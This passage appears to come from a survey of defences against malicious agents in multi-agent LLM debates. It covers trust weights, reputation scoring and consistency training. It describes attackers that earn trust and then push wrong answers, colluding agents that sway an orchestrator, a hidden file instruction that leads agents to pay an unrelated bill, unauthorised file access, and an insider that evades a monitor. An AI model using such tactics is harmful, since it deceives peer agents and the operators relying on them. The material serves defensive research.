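If one question gives too little evidence to judge an agent, a defender can build up trust over many. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested this with a system owner who has the right answers to some questions. Every agent first answers ten warm-up questions alone. Its trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The owner then freezes the weights and shows each agent's weight beside its messages.

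The adaptive attacker in this test answers the warm-up questions correctly and then pushes wrong answers. The paper assumes the attacker knows when the warm-up ends, which it calls the worst case. The table shows the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, averaged over three network arrangements and two question sets.

| Model | No trust weights | Frozen weights, attacker wrong from the start | Frozen weights, attacker right at first | Weights updated later, attacker right at first |
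|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen weights worked well against an attacker that was wrong from the start, but they were far worse than no defence against one that earned trust first. In the second case, attack success was 0.61 to 0.95 for four of the models and 0.46 for the fifth. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without trust weights but the easiest with them.

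The weights alone don't explain such a large effect. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent reads four honest peers and the attacker. If the honest peers got 80% of the warm-up questions right, their weights add up to 2.56, against 1 for the attacker, so a weighted count would still favour the right answer. Yet the attack's average success rate of 0.95 across three network arrangements means it succeeded at least 83% of the time even in the fully connected one. The agents probably followed the peer with the highest score instead of adding up the weights on each side.

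In the last column, the owner keeps checking the agents on a random 20% of questions after the warm-up. This cut attack success from 0.83 to 0.35 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.95 to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust weights. The attacker also keeps its full trust until the first check, which comes after five questions on average. That may be too late if the attacker's target is among those questions.

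These checks cover only initial answers, so they would miss an attacker that begins each debate honestly and starts attacking later, as Fan and colleagues' attackers do. An operator also needs a supply of questions that have known answers and that agents can't distinguish from real work.

Trust has much less effect when agents have to judge for themselves whom to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models two peers' answers to five past questions. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. On the next question, the two swapped roles. The accuracy of a trained Qwen2.5-3B that could read the peers' current reasoning fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems, so it was mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the peers' records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

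Zhou and colleagues treat the model's neglect of its peers' history as a fault. To correct it, they have the model judge its peers' reliability from past answers before it sees the new question. This should help when reliable peers stay reliable. By their own reasoning, though, a model that relied on the record would do much worse when reliable and unreliable peers swap roles. An attacker with a good record also switches from reliable to unreliable.

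### Checking reputation against the current answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, try to keep the benefits of reputation without letting it override what an agent is doing now. Their system, MiniRep, starts with a weight based on an agent's history and adjusts it for each new answer before the group decides. Leaving out some extra penalties, the adjusted weight is

$$w = w_{\text{history}} \times e^{\,3(q - q_{\text{median}}) - 8r}$$

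Here q is the estimated quality of the current answer, $q_{\text{median}}$ is the median quality in the group, and r measures the risk that the agent is malicious.

Suppose an attacker has built up twice the usual historical weight, then gives an answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median, with a risk of 0.1. Its weight falls from 2 to 0.37, while an ordinary agent with median quality and no risk keeps a weight of 1. If the system blocks the answer as malicious, the risk r is at least 0.9 and a further penalty cuts the weight almost to zero. The attacker also carries a record of suspicious behaviour into later questions.

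MiniRep has no answer key, so it estimates quality by combining a small language model's judgement of whether each answer is correct with a score based on the whole group's answers. Three measures of agreement with other agents make up 85% of that group score. Agreement with neighbours therefore strongly influences both an agent's current weight and the reputation it earns. An honest agent that disagrees with the group could lose reputation, as with any credibility score based on the group's own answers.

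The system does limit one kind of misleading agreement, which comes from several agents running the same model. For m agents on one model, the combined weight can't exceed the largest individual weight multiplied by

$$1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m} - 1)$$

Three equally weighted copies therefore count as at most 1.11 agents instead of 3. In the earlier example, where three copies of a weaker model outvoted the best agent in the group, the best agent would outweigh the copies if its reputation were slightly better than theirs.

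The limit could also work against honest agents. If four honest agents run the same model, together they count as 1.15 agents. Two attackers on two other models count as 2, so they would outweigh the honest agents if the current-answer checks did not lower the attackers' weight. The limit also requires information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies it, but a false entry would let copies of one model count as independent agents.

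Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on groups of ten agents, three of them attackers. The system selected seven agents for each decision, and the agents did not debate. In one test, the groups wrote Python programs, and the attackers behaved honestly until they had built up a reputation. The researchers compared MiniRep with the best of seven other methods in each of eight conditions. MiniRep did better in five, tied in two and did worse in one. On average, 81.25% of its programs were correct, compared with 80.25% for the best other method in each condition.

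A one-point lead on 100 tasks is weak evidence. Reputation also mattered less in programming, because every method could run each task's example tests, and the results counted for more than the agents' combined support. A program that failed those tests would usually lose, regardless of its author's reputation.

MiniRep did better on mathematics problems, where a weighted vote decides the answer. Averaged over all groups and attacks, it was right 61.95% of the time, compared with 54.37% for the best other method. But its lead was almost as large without an attack (66.75% against 59.25%), so much of the gain may come from choosing better answers in general. In groups with seven strong and three weaker agents, it beat every other method in all 28 attack conditions, including eight where attackers first earned a good reputation. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained its detection models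 on attacks of that type, so these eight results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar strategy.

### When attackers agree with one another

A reputation system can compare a single attacker with a mostly honest group, but several attackers working together can supply much of the agreement themselves. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five GPT-4o agents and one round of debate. A separate language model, the orchestrator, read the final responses and their evidence and decided the group's answer. The table gives the share of questions that the group answered correctly without an attack but incorrectly with one.

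| Malicious agents out of five | All give the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer | Each sends different answers to different peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% | not tested |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% | not tested |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

Three colluding attackers were two and a half times as successful as three that chose their answers separately. But the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 53 or 54 questions answered correctly without an attack, so 28.30% is 15 questions. Attackers did the least damage to accuracy when they sent different answers to different peers, although fault-tolerance theory treats this as one of the hardest problems. In a debate, this tactic splits support among several wrong answers.

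The colluding attackers mostly failed to persuade the honest agents. In each of these tests, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The attackers seem to have won mainly because they wrote three of the five reports that the orchestrator read. Three attackers that always agree would win every simple majority vote. Their much lower success rate of 28.30% suggests that the orchestrator often weighed the evidence instead of just counting reports.

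This is about the worst case for a defender using neighbour agreement. If both honest agents give the right answer, each agrees with one of its four neighbours and scores 0.25. Each attacker agrees with the other two attackers and scores 0.5. A rule that flags the agents with the lowest agreement will flag the two honest ones.

Self-stability and peer agreement can both fail on the same question. In one benchmark case, the agents had to name the top film in a worldwide box-office table. Both honest agents first gave the right answer, *Avatar*, while the three attackers all said *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading the other responses and searching their documents again, the honest agents did not accept the attackers' answer, but they withdrew their own and reported that the evidence was inconclusive. The attackers had perfect stability and higher agreement, and the orchestrator chose *Endgame*,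 citing their agreement. The low rate of switching to wrong answers is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can also gain by making honest agents unsure.

Stronger models resisted much better. With three colluding attackers, attack success fell to 6.90% (4 of 58 questions) when every agent and the orchestrator ran GPT-5, and to 3.28% (2 of 61) when they ran GPT-6 Astra. The attackers ran the stronger models too, so part of the improvement could have come from attackers following their instructions less faithfully.

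Both signals also depend only on an agent's answers, not on anything else it does. In a variation of the test, three malicious agents tried to get the group to read or change files that the task did not authorise. Unauthorised reads happened in 100% of runs and unauthorised changes in 96%, while the attack success rate on the answer itself stayed below 4%. An agent's answers can therefore look honest while it steers the group into a harmful action.

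In another case, a hidden instruction in a shared file caused the same problem without any malicious agent in the group. The task was to update an address. At first, two of the five agents also recommended paying an unrelated bill. After one round of debate, all five did. Neighbour agreement on the payment was 1 by the end of the debate, and the orchestrator paid the bill. A single agent that read the same files only updated the address.

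### Messages that pass as normal

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) found that malicious messages close to normal ones can get past detectors that rely on embeddings. Also using the model's confidence in each word it wrote improved detection, but this signal weakened as the debate went on and other agents repeated the malicious content. Using this signal requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to words.

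In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a single trained insider lowered debate accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 69% to 25%. A language model monitoring the debates flagged the insider in only 13% of them.

### Training honest agents to keep their answers

A defender that can't identify such an attacker can still try to make the honest agents harder to mislead. Ju and colleagues did this by training the agents on debates that contained an attack. The training favored responses that matched the answer the same agent gave in the corresponding debate without an attacker. According to the paper, this largely removed the effect of both their own insider and the strongest earlier persuasion attack they tested.

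The method needs no answer key, so it is easier to use than the trust checks in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. But agents learn to keep their mistakes. If a group is right 69% of the time without an attacker, returning every agent to the answer it would have given without one can't raise accuracy above 69%.

This defence differs from telling agents to be stubborn, because the reference answer comes from a debate in which the agent could still learn from honest peers. A trained agent may lose that ability, however, because during a real debate it has no undisturbed version of the debate to compare with, and a correct objection from an honest peer may look much like an attacker's argument. A fair test of the defence would therefore also measure how often trained agents accept corrections when nobody is attacking.

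A defender could use both Self-Anchored Consensus, which depends on the receiver recognising a bad argument, and consistency training, which tries to reduce the effect of an argument that the receiver finds convincing.

Consistency training would also make self-stability less useful for finding an attacker that never changes its answer, because honest agents would tend to keep theirs too, like stubborn honest agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Neighbour agreement could become more useful, because honest agents would no longer drift towards the attacker, which would stay an outlier for longer. This benefit depends on most honest agents being right at the start.
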